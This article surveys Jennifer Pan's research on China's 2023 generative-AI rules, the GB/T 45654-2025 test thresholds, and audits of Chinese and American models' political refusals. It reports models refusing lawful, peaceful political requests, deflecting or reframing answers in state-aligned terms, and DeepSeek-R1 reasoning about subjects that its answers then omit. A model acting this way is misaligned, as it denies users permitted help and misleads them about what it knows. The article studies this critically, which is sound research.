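# Jennifer Pan on Chinese AI Regulation, Censorship in Language Models and the Politics of Value Alignment

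## China's censorship system and its 2023 rules for generative AI

Jennifer Pan is a political scientist at Stanford University, where she holds a chair in Chinese studies and is a professor of communication. She studies how governments, especially China's, use censorship and propaganda online, mostly through experiments and very large datasets. Her view of China's AI rules carries weight because she had spent about ten years measuring what Chinese censors remove before they began regulating chatbots.

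China issued its main rules for generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) in the summer of 2023. Pan and her co-author, Xu Xu of Princeton University, argue that these rules extend an existing censorship system to a new technology.

### How political limits get into a model

Developers first pre-train a large language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the model learns to predict how a text continues. If censors have already removed a subject from the Chinese internet, the model has less text about it to learn from. In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings to adjust the model's tone, its usefulness and what it declines to answer. Alignment means making a model behave according to chosen aims and values, and developers do most of that work at this stage.

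Both stages affect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some companies keep their weights private, while others release open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify. A chatbot app usually also has filters that check the question or the answer and can block either. This service-level filtering is part of the app, so it isn't included when someone downloads the weights. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) describe what appears to be such filtering on Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu. Certain questions brought up a suggestion to change the topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the chat history.

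### Censorship by delegation

The Chinese government leaves most censorship to companies. As Pan and Xu describe it, platforms have to monitor and remove content themselves, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees them and can fine them or shut them down. Political scientists call this delegated enforcement. The state does not have to rule on every post, and companies that are unsure what is prohibited have a reason to censor more than the rules require.

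What did the companies delete under this system? Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts put the question to data in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). They built a system that downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could get to them, and then went back to see which posts had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the politically touchy to the harmless, and about 13% of them were gone. The researchers then looked at sudden bursts of discussion and sorted them by the event behind each one. Where the event could bring people together to act, as a protest could, censors deleted posts heavily, whether the writer backed the government or attacked it. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies mostly stayed up if no such event lay behind it. (Pornography and criticism of the censors themselves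 were exceptions, and went too.)

Comparing deleted posts with surviving ones can mislead if the two differ in some unmeasured way. So in 2014 the same three researchers ran an experiment, *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*. They opened accounts on many sites, submitted their own texts at random and recorded which ones survived. They also set up a social media site and had Chinese firms install the usual censoring software on it. As before, they found that censors blocked posts about real events with a potential for collective action but let criticism through.

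### What the Interim Measures require

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has 24 articles, with the main political requirements in Article 4. Services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of values, and must keep out content that the law prohibits. This includes incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harm to national security or the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The article also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy.

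Several duties follow for the provider, the company that offers the service:

- Under Article 7, its training data and any model it builds on must come from lawful sources, and it must work to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".
- Under Article 9, it bears responsibility as the producer of the content.
- Under Article 14, when it discovers illegal content it must stop the output, correct the fault by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities.
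- Under Article 19, it must explain its data sources, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

Article 9 goes further than the earlier rules for social media, under which platforms police what other people write. It holds a chatbot company responsible for the chatbot's text as if the company had written it. Retraining a model under Article 14 also has a wider effect than deleting a bad social media post, because it changes the model itself, and that change carries over wherever the retrained weights are used.

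Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Article 21 sets penalties, mostly by referring to other laws such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. The final text has no fine of its own, although an April 2023 draft proposed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*.

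### Which models the rules cover

Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval of all models originating in China before release, which is a fair summary for the big public chatbots but too broad for everything else. Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, and leaves out companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The April draft would have sent every model through a government review, but 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, explain that the CAC exempted research and internal use after public comment. Article 17 is narrower still and covers only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people, though in practice a general chatbot for the public would be hard to keep out of that category.

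The Measures do not mention open weights. Under the wording of Article 2, a company that published weights for users abroad and offered nothing to the mainland public would have no duty to assess or file the model. But a developer such as DeepSeek publishes weights and also runs a chatbot in China, so it has to make the chatbot's model acceptable to the Chinese regulator. The law does not require it to put the same limits on the weights it releases abroad, but foreign users may get them anyway because training a separate version costs money.

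### Turning "core socialist values" into a test

Engineers need more than a slogan to train a model, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, provides the detail. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). An appendix lists 31 safety risks, eight of them classed as violations of core socialist values. These eight repeat the examples in Article 4 almost word for word, with a catch-all for anything else the law forbids. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

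For each of the eight political headings, the assessor needs at least 50 test questions in a general question bank, at least 20 in a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and at least 200 entries in a keyword list. The whole list must hold at least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates. Another bank holds questions that the model should answer. It covers China's political system, beliefs, national image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot comply by having its model refuse every question about China.

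| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | at least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

Suppose a company has a new chatbot assessed. Reviewers read 1,000 answers and find one of the listed risks in 60 of them. The other 94% are clean, a software check gives the same result, and the model passes this part of the assessment. It also passes the next part by refusing 288 of 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. But it refuses 21 of 300 questions it should answer. That 7% refusal rate is too high, and because the standard requires a model to achieve all the expected results, its output as a whole is non-compliant. The company has to reduce those 21 refusals to 15 while ensuring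 that the model still refuses at least 285 of the questions it should refuse. To do this, it has to teach the model to distinguish a question about the constitution from one about overturning it, and to give an acceptable answer to the first.

The 90% pass mark is looser on politics than it looks. A question bank of the minimum size, 2,000, might include only 400 questions on the eight political risks, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could fail half of those and still pass if it got everything else right. The refusal test leaves much less room for error.

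The standard also sets thresholds for training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a website or other source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. Later, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and 96% must be clean. Once the service is running, the company must screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering forbidden material. The standard therefore covers pre-training, post-training and the filters around the finished model. The 90% test, however, applies to the model's original output, before any other processing. At least on paper, a company with a model that produces too much forbidden content would fail even if it had a good filter, so it has a reason to build the limits into the model's weights.

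The standard contains no sample questions. Whoever prepares the assessment has to write them and specify how to recognise each risk, including what counts as harm to the national image, so enforcement is again delegated. The organisations that drafted the standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Qihoo, the company behind the 360 brand.

The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended, not mandatory. The 90% threshold is in the main text, but the two refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) expresses doubt about how closely companies will follow such standards while racing to release new models. However, the standard's introduction lists supporting the filing process as one of its purposes, so a company that wants to complete its filing would be unwise to treat the thresholds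 as optional.

### Enforcement since 2023

The filing system has grown fast. Pan and Xu cite a CAC figure of 238 services that completed filing in 2024. Another 446 followed in 2025, bringing the running total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the CAC (国家网信办). A further 955 applications had completed local registration, a lighter procedure for products that only call on a model someone else has already filed. A live product must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. The notice doesn't say how many applicants failed or gave up, so these figures don't show how hard the process is.

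The best evidence of what inspectors look at is second-hand. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which reported that specialised CAC teams audited Chinese models "with a strong focus" on appropriate answers to politically sensitive queries. If so, the looseness of the 90% mark may matter little in practice, because the auditors concentrate on the political questions.

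Pan and Xu also draw on the CAC's reports about a campaign against "the abuse of AI technology", which ran from April to July 2025. The regulator says that the model developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting text from the web, and that 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive and pornographic material. BaiChuan's changes affect what a model learns, while those at 360 and DeepInsight sound more like filters outside the model. The CAC is describing its own success, and the passage that Pan and Xu quote mentions no penalty, but the regulator is publicly claiming credit for political changes to named companies' systems.

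The Interim Measures were still the legal basis for filing in November 2026, more than three years after they took effect. The number of related rules has grown, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey from Han Kun, traces their development from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to new measures in 2026 on AI services that imitate human companions. Enforcement intensified during 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to labeling requirements for AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules.

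In July 2026 the CAC asked for comments on a larger change, a complete revision of the general regulation for internet services, which dates from 2000. According to 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the draft would place all internet information services under the leadership of the Party and the guidance of core socialist values, and would add a section on AI. In the state broadcaster's report, 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), Wang Limei, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, praised the draft for giving platforms a substantive duty to manage content, saying that some had taken only technical steps to escape liability afterwards. The duty she described is a form of delegated enforcement.

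### How much of this is censorship?

Pan and Xu call China's AI regulations "an extension of its censorship regime". They also acknowledge that the Measures resemble emerging AI rules elsewhere in seeking to encourage innovation while protecting privacy and public safety. The legal texts support both statements. Most of the 31 risks in the standard would be familiar to a European regulator, including some of the eight political ones, such as the promotion of terrorism. The few distinctly Chinese risks are subversion of the socialist system, harm to the national image, threats to unity and "social stability", and anything covered by the catch-all category.

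The case for continuity is stronger on method, because the regulator and the division of labour between state and company are the same. The trigger for filing also predates the chatbots. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already singled out services able to shape opinion or mobilise society, as 解 and colleagues note, and the Measures adopted that wording. It resembles what King, Pan and Roberts had found in the deletions a decade earlier, when the censors' main concern was people acting together. No document shows that the drafters had this in mind, so the link is an inference.

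The new rules may be stricter than the old practice in one respect. Social media censors left much criticism up, and they could wait to see whether a post drew a large response before removing it. A developer has to decide in advance how its model will respond to a whole class of questions. The list of risks includes "harming the national image", and the model has to meet a 95% refusal target. A cautious company might therefore train its model to refuse criticism that a human censor would have allowed.

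## What comparisons of model answers show about the effect of the rules

If Chinese companies have built political limits into their models, those models should answer questions about Chinese politics differently from models made elsewhere. Pan and Xu put the same questions to Chinese and American models and found a large difference. It is harder to say how much of that difference comes from the 2023 Interim Measures, because Chinese developers also train on different text, sell to different customers, and had already worked under censorship law for years.

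### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, a month before the CAC issued the Measures. They drew on events that censors had deleted from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Every question asks the model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation.

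The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023 and DeepSeek from 2025. The American ones were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Pan and Xu asked each model all 145 questions, in random order, in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Ernie Bot). They measured how often a model refused, how long its answers were, and how many answers were "completely inaccurate", meaning they missed the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to mention her profession and her arrest.

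To count refusals, Pan and Xu searched for short replies containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This method agreed with human and model judgments more than 90% of the time. The table gives results for questions in Chinese. When they ran a model at several temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's wording is), the table gives the results for the lowest temperature.

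| Model | Origin | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average length without refusals, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8.3% | 337 |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22.6% | 425 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 17.7% | 246 |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 8.6% | 447 |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | US | 2.8% | not measured | 328 |
| GPT-4 | US | 2.4% | 10.0% | 382 |
| Llama 2 | US | 1.3% | not measured | 318 |
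| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 6.2% | 513 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 8.0% | 965 |

Even ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, did so more than three times as often as any American model. Pan and Xu's supplementary analysis shows that refusal rates also varied greatly by subject. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom on Chinese leaders, policies or historical events. The order was much the same for the other Chinese models.

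Answer length is weaker evidence of the rules' effect. When refusals are excluded, the Chinese models still gave shorter answers on average, but GPT-4o's very long answers account for much of that gap. DeepSeek and ChatGLM gave longer answers than GPT-4 or Llama 2.

Accuracy doesn't clearly separate the groups either. BaiChuan and ChatGLM have rates of completely inaccurate answers of about 8%, within the American range of 6 to 10%, and neither is significantly worse than GPT-3.5. BaiChuan's rate probably understates how often its answers were wrong, because it refused 60% of questions and the percentages appear to count refusals in the total. If they do, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate.

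The false answers took three forms. Some disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China showed that he was one. Others avoided the subject, as when a model described internet censorship as lawful management that keeps the web clean and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. The rest were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. This may not have been deliberate, since models often make things up about people who rarely appear in their training data, and censors had removed a lot of the Chinese text about Liu.

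### Could something else explain the gap?

Pan and Xu considered several other explanations, starting with training data. If gaps in Chinese text fully explained the refusals, a model should refuse much less when asked in English. They tested every model except Ernie Bot in both languages. All of these models refused more often in Chinese, but the language made much less difference than whether the developer was Chinese or American. The language of the question is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Chinese and American models. This is weaker evidence against training data as the explanation, since a model can use what it learned in one language when answering in another.

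Chinese models might also differ from American ones because they are technically weaker or made for customers who want different things. To test this, Pan and Xu chose 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that people can discuss publicly in China or on which the official position is well known. The subjects include Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the famine of 1959–61 and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, so the questions are only relatively mild. On these questions the Chinese models refused much less, and the gap with the American models shrank.

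Suppose a model refuses 36% of all 145 questions but only 5% of the 30 milder ones (the figures for the milder questions are made up for illustration). It then refuses about 52 questions in total, including only one or two of the milder ones. The other 51 or so refusals come from the remaining 115 questions, a rate of about 44%. A model that was simply less capable, or designed for people with no interest in politics, should refuse both groups at similar rates.

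The test is good evidence against those two explanations, but it can't rule out missing training data. Pan and Xu searched for the subject of each milder question on Baidu, whose results are censored, to make sure that information was available. A Chinese model's training data would therefore have included plenty about those 30 questions, while many of the other 115 concern subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese web. Gaps in the data would produce the same pattern. A stock apology, though, looks more like something a developer trained the model to give, because a model with a gap in its knowledge often invents an answer, as with Liu Xiaobo.

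ChatGLM provides the only comparison over time. The version Pan and Xu tested, released before the Measures took effect, refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32 to 60% for the three later Chinese models. American refusal rates barely changed over the same period. This is what one would expect if the rules had an effect, but the comparison is between different companies and includes only one model from before the Measures. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. ChatGLM still had political limits. Its refusal rate was well above the American level, and Chinese companies were already answerable for forbidden content under older laws.

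### How far Pan goes on cause

Pan and Xu call their study observational and say it doesn't establish a causal link between regulatory pressure and what the models do. They conclude that government regulation "may be an important factor".

Pan was firmer when Truex, a fellow China scholar, asked her about the research in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, a 2026 podcast interview with her and Margaret Roberts. She said that China requires models on its domestic market to censor, that the companies have complied, and that "we see a very clear change after the policy came out". The published evidence for a change over time is the ChatGLM comparison, which is too limited to support that last claim alone. She may also have been thinking of the regulator's regular reports of corrections issued to Chinese companies, which she went on to mention.

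That record strengthens the case. When officials set targets for what a model must refuse and then check companies' systems, the companies' models would probably refuse more. It is unclear how much the 2023 rules added to the gap that older censorship law and a censored web would have produced. To measure that, researchers would need something like two versions of one company's model, identical except that only one had to satisfy the regulator.

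In the same interview, Pan also pointed to "pre-censored" Chinese training text and to filtering by the app. The study leaves out much of the app's filtering because Pan and Xu mostly reached the models through an API, the connection programmers use. They also did not count account suspensions that may follow repeated blocked questions.

### The same request in different countries

A comparison between companies always mixes the effect of regulation with the effects of everything else that differs between them. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by changing one detail of a request and comparing the same model's responses. Their main comparison covered Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 from China, and GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from the United States. Most of these systems are newer than the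 ones Pan and Xu used.

Liu and colleagues first made an ordinary comparison between Chinese and American models, which was inconclusive. They asked the models for help with harmful political projects, such as manipulating an election, and with non-political harms of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them gave a difference at least that large. When Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points, which shows how much an average over a few models can depend on which ones researchers choose. This doesn't overturn Pan and Xu's result, because they asked models for facts, not for help with harmful projects.

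The experiment comparing answers from the same model gave much clearer results. Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests for lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics, from pensions to voter identification. They set each request in China, in a foreign country and in an invented place, for a total of 216 prompts, changing only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

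General caution about politics would not produce this pattern. The models also refused more often when asked to help organise people than when asked to help with writing or research. They refused 23.6% of requests to write or research something in support of the government, and 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in its support. For requests against the government, the figures were 41.7% and 65.7%. Organising raised refusals by only 8 points when the request was non-political, so a general tendency to refuse help with events doesn't fully explain the difference.

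This closely resembles what King, Pan and Roberts had found on social media, where the potential for collective action mattered more to censors than criticism did. The models are less selective than the human censors were. They refused about 42% of requests to criticise the government without trying to involve anyone else. Three of the four models could recognise the difference, correctly labelling such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time when asked in Chinese to classify the same requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make their models refuse too much because refusing too little could get the developers into trouble, although the experiment can't confirm this motive.

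Chinese regulation can explain only part of the pattern, because the American models showed a milder version of it. They refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Models may learn about other countries' laws and apply them on their own. Osmonbekov (2026), in the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ …*, reports on a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta. Ten commercial models, mostly American, refused 34% of requests for political criticism aimed at countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those aimed at freer countries. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia. Some models refused nothing, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

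### From refusing to reframing

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese. The effect of mobilisation was about the same, but the gap between China and foreign countries fell by 42 points, partly because the models refused less openly. In Chinese, 23% of political answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would miss these answers, which gave heavily qualified advice, for example, or referred the user to official channels.

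An audit of DeepSeek in early 2025 had already suggested this. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 subjects taken from an archive of censored articles. The system blocked or returned nothing for only 12 of them (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), R1's written reasoning before the answer mentioned the subject, but the answer contained none of the subject's key words. This happened with none of 20 comparison subjects unrelated to China.

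Qiu and colleagues think this suggests that the model suppresses things it knows. The word count alone can't establish that, because key words would also be lost if the reasoning merely repeated the question and the answer was a stock apology. So they also gave R1's reasoning to a second DeepSeek model and compared its answers with R1's. R1's answers more often left out words such as "transparency", "government" and "oversight". The two models' answers differed significantly more on public health and social rights than on the comparison subjects.

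Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the less visible kind of censorship directly in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, with pictures of politically sensitive subjects and text questions about some of the same subjects. They used two other AI models to check all 21,708 answers for refusals and for "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that promote the government's version of events. For example, one answer described tanks on a Beijing avenue as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

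Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, state-aligned framing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, then 21.4%, then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and then 2.0%, before rising to 4.6%. A keyword search for refusals, similar to Pan and Xu's method, caught only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers. A falling refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a company has relaxed its political limits.

The trend rests on four models from one company, which also differ in size and, in the last case, in design. Judging whether an answer promotes an official line is difficult, too: three human experts agreed on this much less than on refusals. Compared with the experts' majority view, the AI judges missed more than half of the state-aligned answers, so the true rates may be higher. (Pan gave the researchers feedback on an early draft.)

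All four Qwen models came out while the Measures were in force, so the law's introduction can't explain the change between them. The tests used to apply the law might explain it, because the national standard's 5% limit on refusing questions that a model ought to answer gives developers a reason to replace refusals with acceptable answers. But the standard took effect only in November 2025, after three of the four models were out, and no evidence from Alibaba links it to the change.

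Yang and colleagues also found that the language of the prompt mattered about as much as the model's origin. State-aligned framing appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones. It appeared in 12.9% of answers from Chinese models and 4.0% of answers from non-Chinese models, but the size of that gap depended on which AI judge they used, and the gap was not statistically significant once they compared models and corrected for multiple tests. Pan and Xu had found that language had a much smaller effect on refusals. This may be because refusals depend mostly on what the developer decides, while the slant of an answer also depends on the text the model learned from.

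### What models learn from a censored web

Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the influence of that text in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for passages that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, but the share was 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. Commercial models had evidently learned some of this material, because when given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, they completed it correctly 3 to 10% of the time.

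Waight and colleagues tested whether propaganda in training data changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2, an American open-weight model, and trained it further on state media. After just 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. This is a reason for caution about Pan and Xu's English test, because a slant learned from Chinese text may also affect what a model writes in English.

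Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain the commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human readers who didn't know which language an answer came from found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Osmonbekov reports figures of 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries, models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its country's main language if the press there was less free.

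The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that studies internet censorship, reached a similar result with a different method. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for "censorship bias", the effect of training a model on text that censors have filtered. They built a classifier that could tell censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy and applied it to the answers of popular models. Yang and colleagues describe the method as comparing answers in simplified characters, used in mainland China, with answers in traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Ahmed and colleagues found signs of the bias in every model they tested, including Western ones.

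The developers of Claude and GPT-4o do not have to satisfy the CAC, so the 2023 Interim Measures can't explain why those models' Chinese answers are friendlier to Beijing. State control of the media is a better explanation, and it would affect Chinese models as well. A favourable tone in a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the Measures affected its answers. Refusals to answer factual questions are stronger evidence, because American models trained on some of the same Chinese text almost never refused Pan and Xu's questions.

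## Whose political values alignment puts into a model

American developers also use post-training to make their models refuse some requests, such as explaining how to make nerve gas. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to give the answers that human raters prefer. The same procedure can teach a model to decline a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests if the raters treat it as dangerous. Developers often say they want a model to be helpful and harmless, but this leaves open whom it should help and who decides what is harmful.

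*Adversarial Alignment* (2026) uses red-teaming, a safety technique in which one model writes hostile material to find another model's weak points. One of its prompts tells a model to write, as test cases, false statements that smear China. Another tells a model to give answers that are accurate, positive and in line with the core socialist values. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* lists keyword filtering and "value alignment training" as the two kinds of censorship that registered chatbots probably undergo. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature inside DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that it labels "Chinese government alignment", which suggests that some of the political slant is in the models themselves and not only in the filters around them.

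Pan and Xu instead treat state intervention as a source of bias, distinct from the biases that models pick up from society, which most earlier research studied. Pan addresses alignment more directly in a paper with eleven coauthors, which says that developers could adapt refusal methods designed for safety to political questions, and that the people who supply data and ratings sometimes intend to shape a model's output. The wider claim, that alignment gives governments a ready-made way to build their political limits into models, is an inference from these passages. Other researchers make that claim outright, as in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026).

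A state's rules do not necessarily replace everything else a model has learned. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that U.S. values persist in Chinese models. This would make sense if developers train models to handle a list of political risks and leave the models' other opinions mostly unchanged.

### Why no model can be politically neutral

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which Pan co-wrote, argues that a developer who wants to avoid aligning a model with one political side can't align it with no side instead. Neutrality here means not favouring some political viewpoints over others. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

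Part of their argument comes from political philosophy. An answer halfway between left and right is itself a political position rather than a neutral one. The ideal of neutrality also rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares. Silence isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever is already stronger. For example, a country that stays out of a war between a strong state and a weak one often benefits the strong one. Similarly, a model that won't discuss a protest leaves the official account of it unchallenged.

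People write the training text, choose what to include and rate the model's answers, and their biases get into the model. Models also generate text partly at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

Fisher and colleagues add that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know. This is the weakest part of their case, because a model could be neutral even if nobody could verify it. They also concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which political principles don't assume that one idea of the good life is better than the others. People would still have to accept values such as tolerance as its basis.

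They still think neutrality is worth approximating, and borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that it comes in degrees. Reasonable people disagree about politics, and a more neutral model leaves people freer to make up their own minds. But many users prefer a model that agrees with them, companies have their own free speech rights, and a model that includes every viewpoint may have to include worse information.

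The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) defines neutrality by what people think of an answer rather than by a neutral point. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. An answer that 70% of each side approves would do better than one that 90% of the left and 50% of the right approve. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes related research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users saw a left-leaning slant in popular models and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and more trusted. Someone still has to decide which sides count, and a Chinese regulator would hardly accept supporters of Taiwanese independence as one of them.

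### Eight ways to get closer

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Four apply to a single answer (the output), three to a model's behaviour across many questions and users (the system), and one to all the models people can use (the ecosystem).

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
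| Output | Avoidance | It says something related but doesn't answer directly | Confusing, and the facts it picks may carry a slant |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output | Output transparency | It takes a side and describes its bias | The biased answer may still persuade |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It treats different users and comparable topics alike | Little room for personal needs |
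| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System | System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases | The biases remain |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different biases | Contradictory answers, and some unsafe models |

The paper also gives each technique a formal definition. Call the model *M*, the user's question *x* and the answer *M*(*x*). Refusal is then

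*M*(*x*) = ∅,

which means that the answer has no content. Reasonable pluralism is

*M*(*x*) = {*y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₘ},

where the *y*s are all *m* reasonable viewpoints on the question. If there are four reasonable views on gun control and the model gives three, it falls short. Neutrality through diversity compares the answers of *n* different models to the same question:

Var({*M*₁(*x*), …, *M*ₙ(*x*)}) > *k*.

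Var measures how much the answers differ, and *k* is the smallest acceptable variance. Suppose researchers score answers about taxes from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). Five models that all score −0.4 have a variance of zero. Five models that score −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 have a variance of 0.5, so with *k* set at 0.3 only the second group would pass. Oddly, a market split evenly between −1 and +1 would have an even higher variance, 1, although it would contain no moderate models.

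A developer could use a fixed decision tree to choose which technique to use for a given answer. In the paper's example, the choice depends on whether the user wants facts or an opinion, whether people dispute the matter and whether a balanced overview is feasible. If the user asks about an undisputed fact, such as where to vote, the model simply answers. Alternatively, users could vote on the answers they prefer, which adapts better to unusual questions but gives majorities an advantage. Neither method removes the political choice. The example tree classifies "Should we have slavery?" as a question with little or no real debate, and most people would agree, but a censor could classify Taiwan's status the same way.

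### A small test and a nutrition label

Fisher and colleagues tried the framework on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, all now old models. Asked for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers. R1 took a side without saying so in 20.8% of its answers, and Llama did so in 8.1%. R1 also failed to refuse 83% of harmful questions, though it gave evasive replies to 67% and took a side in only 10%.

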